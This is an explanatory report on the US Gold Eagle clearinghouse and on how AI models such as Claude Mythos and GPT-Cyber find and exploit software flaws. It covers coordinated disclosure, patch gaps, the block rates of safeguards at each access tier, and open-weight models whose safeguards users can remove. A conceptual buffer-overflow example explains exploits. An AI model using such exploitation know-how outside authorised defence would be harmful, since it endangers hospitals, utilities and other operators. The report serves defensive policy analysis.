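# Gold Eagle: the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

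## How software flaws are reported and fixed

Gold Eagle is a voluntary clearinghouse for pooling reports of software flaws and coordinating repairs among US government agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (banks, power, water, hospitals and other systems whose failure would seriously harm the country). The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July 2026 as a joint effort of the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. Gold Eagle does not order companies to make repairs (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

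The US government created Gold Eagle in response to a new generation of AI models that are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, CNN's Gold reported. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, validate them, prioritize fixes and help distribute patches. Researchers, software makers and public coordinators had long been doing most of this work, one case at a time.

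### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Picread, an invented example, is a library (ready-made code that other programmers build into their own products) for opening image files. A few volunteers maintain it, and it is open source, so anyone may read the code and reuse it. Thousands of products use picread, including a hospital's scan viewer, a bank's app for depositing cheques by photo and the display screens in a water plant's control room.

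Every image file starts with a few numbers that give the picture's size. Picread reads those numbers, reserves that much memory and copies the picture into it. The programmer forgot to add a check that the picture fits. Suppose someone makes a file that states a size of 1,000 bytes but contains a picture of 5,000 bytes. The extra 4,000 bytes spill into the neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever the program kept there, which may include the location of the next instruction it will run.

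If the surplus bytes are random, the program just crashes. An exploit is a file whose surplus bytes make the program run instructions the attacker chose. If a hospital clerk opens such a file, the attacker controls the scan viewer and can reach any patient records the viewer can. Researchers also write demonstration code like this, called a proof of concept, to convince a software maker that a flaw is real. Publishing a proof of concept makes attacks more likely, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

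The patch for picread adds one line that rejects any file whose contents exceed the reserved space. Until the hospital has the patch, staff can block image attachments from outside. Blocking them is a mitigation, which lowers the risk without removing the flaw. The term "remediation" covers both patches and mitigations.

Writing the fix might take an afternoon, but publishing it reveals the flaw, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was missing. Every product without the patch then becomes easier to attack. In June 2026, CISA warned that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and the first attacks (CISA, 2026).

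### From private report to public advisory

The usual answer to this problem is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. The period of silence is called an embargo. CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has arranged such disclosures since its founding in 1988, and its guides are a standard reference.

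CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the work of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) among several roles. The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The software maker, or the maintainer of an open-source project, checks the report and writes the patch. A coordinator brings the parties together, and can also check the report and give advice. The operator, whom CERT/CC calls the deployer, runs the software and installs the fix. One organisation can hold several roles. A cloud company, for example, both makes and runs software. Only the operator can install the fix, so even if everyone else has done their part, the hospital's viewer will still be open to attack until someone at the hospital updates it.

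Many cases need no coordinator. Ideally, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the finder writes to picread's maintainers, who confirm the flaw, reply quickly and say when they expect to release a patch. The finder may test the patch. Each side drafts an advisory (a public notice that describes the flaw and where to get the fix) and shows it to the other. They publish on the same day.

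CERT/CC concedes that this is "very idealized". A software maker may not answer, or may dispute that the flaw exists. Sometimes a dozen companies have the same problem and the finder doesn't know who the others are. A coordinator can help in these cases.

CISA is one such coordinator, and Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, supports it in the work. The laboratory's team lead, Kendall Bean (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*, goes through the process in five stages:

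1. Analysts take in reports from researchers and software makers, gather others from public sources and add what CISA's own analysis has found. They search existing records and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, then open a case.
2. An analyst puts the researcher in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. Where necessary, a validation laboratory assesses how much harm it could do.
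3. The maker works on a patch, while Idaho's staff mediate between the maker's development schedule and the researcher's deadline for going public. If no patch is possible, the parties prepare mitigations, using the maker's advice where they can get it and otherwise that of the researcher and the laboratory.
4. The researcher tests the patch or mitigation where possible. The laboratory steps in if either side has stopped cooperating. The publication date leaves time for the fix to roll out.
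5. The analyst drafts an advisory, the researcher and the maker review it, and CISA publishes it on its website. A record also goes to the CVE Program, the public numbering system for flaws. The number itself can come at any point in the process.

Bean's analysts "ask" and encourage, but nobody has the power to compel action at any of the five stages. The researcher's deadline probably puts the most pressure on a slow maker, since the flaw will become public whether or not the patch is ready. The process ends at publication, and nobody in it is responsible for checking that operators installed the patch.

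According to Bean, analysts prefer to hold these conversations on VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform that CERT/CC built and CISA sponsored. CERT/CC announced in *VINCE* (2020) that it had begun using the platform that March and had chosen to stop relaying every message. Reporters and makers would instead share one discussion for each case, and could still use private channels. CERT/CC hoped this would reduce the work on each case and let it handle more cases. VINCE remained the main platform until 17 September 2026, when CISA launched VINCE-NT, a successor that it hosts itself, as French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

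This process depends on someone being able to receive a report and act on it. On 15 July 2026, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published advice for software makers. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests that a maker respond to a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keep vulnerability reports apart from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The agencies accept that expectations differ for open-source maintainers, but the list of things a project should have is still long. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation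 (OpenSSF), includes a vulnerability team, a channel for reports, a private place to write patches and a list of people to warn under embargo. Picread's volunteers would have to do this work in their evenings, without the staff that a large software company has.

### The CVE system and the lists built on it

Three public records matter once a flaw is out, and people often confuse them.

The first is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw one ID number, so that a bank, a scanner company and a government agency know they mean the same flaw. CISA sponsors the programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, but other organisations assign most of the numbers. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and coordinators can become numbering authorities for an agreed range of products, and CISA counted 453 of them in a 2025 statement.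 An authority can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and fill in the record later. A published record needs the number, a description and at least one public reference. CISA and its partners call CVE records a prerequisite for the US government's response to vulnerabilities, so a flaw without a number is hard for federal defenders to act on.

A CVE record can contain little detail. The National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, lists every CVE and has traditionally added information such as a severity score and the affected products. Security teams use this information to decide what to patch first. In April 2026, before Gold Eagle existed, NIST stopped trying to add it to every record because it lacked the capacity (NIST 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly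 a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's staff processed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. NIST now adds details only to records that meet its priority criteria. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and adds details to them only on request.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used or tried to use it, and the affected organisation can take a clear action to address it. An attack on a decoy computer counts as evidence, but a researcher's proof of concept does not. A directive of 10 June 2026 requires federal civilian agencies to set their patching priorities using four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much damage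 a successful attack would do. CISA urges private operators to use the catalogue too, but they are not required to.

The catalogue is good evidence of which flaws attackers are using now. By design, it does not help with flaws that a researcher or an AI model has just found and no attacker has used. Someone has to judge those by their likely consequences.

### Why a shared library needs a coordinator

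Picread's maintainers can fix the library but not the scan viewer, whose maker copied picread into the product years ago. That maker must now build in the new version, test the result and send it to hospitals. The bank's app and the water plant's screens come from other companies, which must update their products too. According to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, large groups of users usually stay exposed while they wait for their own product's maker to update it.

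Each additional organization that a fix must pass through lowers the chance that it will reach customers on time, or at all. CERT/CC gives the example of Android phones in about 2015. A fix to a library had to go from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the mobile network, which ran its own tests, and then to the customer.

If open-source maintainers publish a patch without warning, they expose every product that still contains the old code. They can instead warn the product makers first, under a single embargo, so that as many as possible can release their fixes together. But maintainers often have no list of who uses their code, because nobody has to ask permission. A coordinator can keep the contacts, decide whom to tell and hold everyone to one release date.

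CERT/CC acknowledges that a coordinator is almost certain either to miss an affected company or to make companies that are ready wait for those that are not. During the wait, attackers may find the same flaw independently. CISA and its partners also warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident. No embargo length or choice of participants avoids both risks, and a clearinghouse that brings in more parties will increase the risk of a leak.

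Sometimes two finders discover the same flaw. A famous example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, which received two CVE numbers before the programme withdrew one. CERT/CC describes documented cases as relatively rare. They should become common if many organisations run similar AI models over the same popular code, and coordinators will then need to recognise duplicate reports before several teams start work on the same flaw.

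Flaws are even harder to fix when many makers have each written the same mistake into their own code, perhaps by copying a faulty example from a tutorial, because no single patch can correct all their products. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with such an error in their encrypted connections, and had to deal with thousands of makers.

### Why industrial operators patch slowly

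The bank can probably update its app within days, but the water plant may need longer. Its screens belong to an industrial control system, the computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery, and a failed update can stop that machinery. Dean Parsons, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advises operators against trying to patch everything. Parsons says the better-run ones install updates during planned engineering maintenance windows, after engineers have weighed the effect on safety. A patch released the week after such a window may go unused until the next one.

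Fear of downtime keeps many from patching regularly. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reported a 2024 survey of 150 executives in which 85% of organisations did not regularly patch their operational technology (OT), the industry's term for such equipment. The company behind the survey, TXOne Networks, sells industrial security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the reluctance fits what Parsons describes.

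Some flaws will never be patched. Industrial machinery can outlast its maker's support for the software inside it, and Smart Industry's *'Legacy' cyber risk* points out that a new flaw in an unsupported system has no remedy. CISA advises taking products off the network once they can no longer receive updates. A water utility cannot easily do that with the computers that run its pumps, so the flaw remains and the utility has to rely on mitigations, such as cutting the control room off from the internet and office email.

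## Spring 2026: AI models find flaws faster than they can be fixed

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding serious flaws was slow and expensive. In early 2026, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) became good enough at finding them to overwhelm the people who check reports and write patches. By November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported more than 5,000 suspected flaws to open-source projects. It knew of patches for about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

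### Twenty-two flaws in Firefox

In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Anthropic wanted a harder test, so its researchers collected past CVEs in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, and asked the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce them. It reproduced a high percentage, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data, so the researchers could not tell how much it had worked out for itself. They therefore asked it to look for new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

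Anthropic's researchers began with the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory flaw. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues checked it again. The team then reported the flaw to Mozilla, with a patch that Claude had written and the team had tested. Meanwhile, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's staff then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each report first.

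In two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 files of code, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla announced on 6 March that it had fixed more than 100 of the bugs, including all 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

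So about four in five reports concerned ordinary bugs, and Mozilla fixed most of those too. Mozilla had enough staff to sort 112 reports, but picread does not have enough volunteers. The reports were also unusually easy to use. Mozilla's team told Anthropic that it trusted them because they included a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a suggested patch.

Anthropic also asked Claude to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, Claude succeeded with two flaws. Both exploits worked only in a test setup from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long. A month later, it announced a model that was far better at exploiting flaws.

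### How a model finds and confirms a flaw

A model needs a copy of the code and an isolated computer where it can build and run the program. It reads the code, looks for places where the program handles data from outside, and guesses what might go wrong there. Then it writes a test input, runs the program, reads the result and tries again.

In picread, a model might find that nothing compares the size stated in the file with the size of the picture. It could then make a test image and open it in picread under a tool that raises an alarm whenever the program writes outside the memory it reserved. The alarm is evidence that does not depend on the model's own judgment. Anthropic calls such a tool a "task verifier" and found that Claude works best when it has one. A patch needs two such checks, one to confirm that the original test input no longer causes the fault and another to confirm that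 the program's ordinary tests still pass.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells a tool called Codex Security that works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it also tries to determine whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. The customer's staff decide which findings to pursue and which patches to accept.

A reproducible crash may not matter if, for example, the faulty function only receives data from the program itself, which the maintainer may know. For most of its open-source findings, Anthropic therefore planned for a person to reproduce the fault, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write the report. The model can find possible flaws much faster than people can check and report them.

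### Restricted access to the new models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

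Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, soon provided outside evidence as well. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks on computer networks.

Anthropic gave the model to a closed group under the name Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

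Access to the model was restricted because a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a product's maker or a criminal. Safeguards can block dangerous requests, but Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Limiting access to vetted defenders gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equivalent model.

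OpenAI took a somewhat different view. A week after the Mythos announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The new version could also analyse finished programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI kept the ordinary model public, behind safeguards, and let people apply for more access by proving who they were. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to this scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. But at first it released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for testing.

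OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Four days later it launched Daybreak, which combines its models with Codex Security to find, check and fix flaws, according to Jungco's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). In August it added GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak into two levels of access. In an internal test, the new model carried out 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). So approved users at the higher level mainly gain a model that will carry out their requests, in exchange for accepting identity checks and monitoring.

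When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched three months later, also brings companies and agencies together, but under government departments.

### Where "more than 10,000" comes from

An often-cited figure from this period is that AI had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It comes from Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found these flaws in roughly a month, mostly in their own software. The figure includes only flaws rated high or critical, the top two of the four usual severity levels.

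Outsiders cannot check the total because Anthropic published no list. It argued that details would endanger users until patches were widely installed, and withholding them until then is normal in coordinated disclosure. A few partners' results make the number plausible. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148.

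In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 had been rated high or critical so far, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The 129,000 isn't comparable to the earlier 10,000 because it includes flaws of every severity. It also comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, but it extrapolated that from the partners who replied.

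Neither announcement gave the total number of the partners' flaws that had patches. The open-source work is better documented because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and other Claude models over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and six outside security firms checked part of the output. The table compares the counts from May with those on the dashboard of 2 November. The May counts come from the May update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied figures to a security mailing list at the time.

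| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, so Claude's 37,966 candidates were not all confirmed flaws. By November, people had reviewed about 17% of them, and 94% of those reviewed were real. The models were less reliable at judging severity. In May, reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws, so Claude had overrated nearly a third.

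Many confirmed flaws then took some time to reach maintainers. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached a maintainer. Part of the difference is a backlog, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. The backlog is smaller than the full difference because the confirmed total also includes duplicates and flaws that somebody had already reported.

The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers, including Mozilla, had asked for this. Since an unknown share of these reports are false alarms, maintainers probably fix a larger share of real flaws than the 629 patches out of 5,087 reports suggest.

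In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Its policy allows maintainers 90 days, and most of that time remained. It was probably missing patches that were released without a public notice. Its reports were also adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". By November the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were more than five months old, so the 90-day period no longer explained why any of them lacked patches. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of these will have been duplicates or false alarms, but probably not most.

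Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a harsher conclusion. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 217 fixes. News coverage repeated that number, including *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in the public ledger, where Anthropic records each finding as a coded fingerprint and reveals the details later. The dashboard's total is 629. Garrity also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. It is fairer to compare fixes with the number of reports sent, though most of those reports still have no known patch.

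Garrity's count of duplicates better shows what a clearinghouse would have to do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger marked two findings as duplicates in early September. By November it marked about 1,654. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of reports sent, fell between October and November because many reports had turned out to repeat its other findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic could spot these duplicates because it had all the records. Two companies that scan the same library and keep their findings secret can't spot duplicates this way.

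Patching goes faster when the owner of the code does the scanning. Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers in the spring, and in three weeks they used it with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over twenty times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of at the time. Anthropic explained that the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

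OpenAI's figures also come mostly from owners. OpenAI reported that by 22 June Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. These totals include findings of every severity. In April, OpenAI had said that the tool had helped fix more than 3,000 high and critical flaws. The patch rate can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many findings remain open.

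OpenAI nevertheless described the problem in almost the same terms as Anthropic, writing in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. Its own research then added to the flaws waiting to be fixed. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had identified more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of one popular operating system, each of which could give a user or program powers it should not have. OpenAI was still working with partners and the open-source community to disclose and fix them.

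### The strain on maintainers and databases

High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and they had to read each one to know it was poor.

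Widely used projects often depend on very few people. OpenAI cites a study of such projects by the Linux Foundation and Harvard. In 94% of the projects examined, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

Companies and maintainers haven't settled who should check reported flaws. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, and it accuses Anthropic of shifting validation onto maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this, in which OpenAI pays security engineers, working with the firm Trail of Bits, to validate findings and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees them. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl. The first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues for review but only dozens of accepted patches.

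The number of publicly recorded flaws, or CVEs, also rose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the CVEs that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, had published. In June 2026 they published more than 3.5 times as many high and critical CVEs as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch thinks AI almost certainly caused some of the rise, but that more people may also have been looking for bugs.

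Glasswing's credited findings can explain only a little of this growth. VulnCheck attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic by early November, roughly 0.5% of all those published in 2026. The real share could be larger, because partners that fix their own products may not say which model they used. The 0.5% figure implies that 80,000 to 100,000 CVEs were published in about ten months, roughly twice as many as NIST's staff processed in all of 2025, when they already had a backlog.

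As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. This is the best argument that the alarm was overdone, and it fits with the models' tendency to overrate severity. It is weaker evidence about the unpatched flaws, most of which remain secret. The count also misses any attacks that nobody noticed.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October, which observers named "Black October". One of the flaws was in GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build their code. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Lambert notes that emergency responders to cyberattacks were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs.

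Publishing a fix also became riskier. Firefox is open source, so its corrected code is public before the finished update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an October experiment that gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Eight months earlier, one of the best closed models had produced two crude exploits against a weakened browser for about $4,000. The test conditions differed, so the costs are only roughly comparable. Still, an attacker with a modest budget may now be able to attack before even a careful user has an update to install.

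### How long restricted access buys time

By autumn both companies were giving more defenders access. On 6 October Anthropic opened three levels of access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, for security teams that pass its checks. The Hacker News reported how the safeguards at these levels handled 50 simulated attack tasks with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the level for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. At the level for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The public therefore lacks this ability largely because of a filter that the company controls.

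No such filter protects an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. The value of restricting access to closed models therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months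 older. AISI gives this longer test less weight because it draws on fewer examples. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the best closed US models.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached that much earlier on an index of cyber ability. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, open-weight models would match it in October or early November.

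A model that anyone can download seems to have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview almost on schedule. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found it about equal to Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has more capable models than Mythos 5. But AISI treats Mythos 5 as the frontier of June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with the earlier Mythos Preview about seven months after Preview was announced. A water plant that stops its pumps for maintenance once a year might have had no chance to install fixes in that time.

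## May and June 2026: the executive order that required a clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 has one sentence about the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Most of the argument over the order was about another part, under which AI companies could let the government examine new models before releasing them. That argument delayed the signing by twelve days but did not change the sentence about the clearinghouse.

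### The cancelled signing

CAISI, which is part of NIST, was already testing new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST (2026) explained on 5 May that companies often gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of. After the Mythos announcement, the White House drafted an order that would make early access more formal and add cyber-defence measures. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release. The draft, which leaked two days later, was milder and said developers could offer access for up to 90 days.

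Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start. Some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and worried that the order could shrink the US lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

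Press accounts differ on whether David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, spoke to the president that morning or the evening before. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, summarised reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Some critics feared that a 90-day window would delay products, or keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. Others asked why the Treasury should help evaluate AI models. Gizmodo also cites a Politico report that some leading chief executives simply couldn't attend the ceremony.

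None of these objections concerned the clearinghouse. The order also had backers inside the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Senior aides eventually persuaded Trump that the government could not delay a framework indefinitely, according to Wired's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day.

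The only substantive change from the leaked draft was to cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, argues that the cut shows the order's opponents saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. The cut may also have been an ordinary compromise, since a shorter test can still find problems.

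### The clearinghouse clause, phrase by phrase

Section 2(d) makes the Treasury secretary responsible for forming an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". This surprised several commentators, because CISA already coordinates vulnerability reports. Bessent must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. He must also consult the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA's director, and the Department of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The clause does not require their agreement, and it contains no procedure for settling a dispute, for example if CISA wanted to warn the public about a flaw and the NSA wanted to wait.

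The Treasury had 30 days, until 2 July, to "form" the clearinghouse. The order sets no date by which the clearinghouse must handle a report or help deliver a patch. The White House announced Gold Eagle twelve days after the deadline.

The order also does not define "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The tasks in the clause cover software vulnerabilities in general, so a flaw in picread would qualify whether a person or a model had found it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the clearinghouse more narrowly, as a centre for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats".

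The Treasury is to do this "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". Because collaboration is voluntary, Anthropic may keep its findings to itself and a hospital may ignore every message it receives. The phrase also leaves out the people who write most of the patches, such as Picread's volunteers and the company that makes the scan viewer. The Treasury may invite them, but a clearinghouse with only the two named groups would have many members who find flaws or use the software and few who can fix it.

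The clearinghouse must first coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, which means arranging who scans what to avoid repeated effort. If two AI companies both plan to examine picread, someone has to know before they start. That requires a shared record of which versions each company has scanned, with which model, and what it found. A second scan with a different model may find different flaws, so the clearinghouse would also have to decide when repeating a scan is worthwhile. It would have to guard the record closely, because an attacker would want a list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

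The order does not specify whether "scanning" means reading code or probing live systems. Reading a copy of picread's code harms nobody, but probing the computers that run a water plant's pumps could disrupt them. It would also require the utility's permission and probably an engineer on duty.

The clearinghouse must also discover and validate flaws. "Discovers" implies that it does more than collect other people's reports. Either the government or participants acting on the clearinghouse's behalf would have to run models, which requires computing power and access to capable models. Validation requires skilled people, who are scarcer than either, as Anthropic's backlog showed. To handle findings from several such companies, the clearinghouse would need either many more reviewers or a rule that companies check their findings before submitting them.

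Next, it coordinates and prioritises remediation. Suppose it has confirmed a flaw in picread and another in a program that only a few offices use. To rank them, it must know which products contain picread, which of those products run in hospitals or water plants, and what an attacker could do there. Operators and product makers hold much of this information. The clearinghouse must then find someone to write the fix, agree an embargo and prepare mitigations for places that cannot patch soon.

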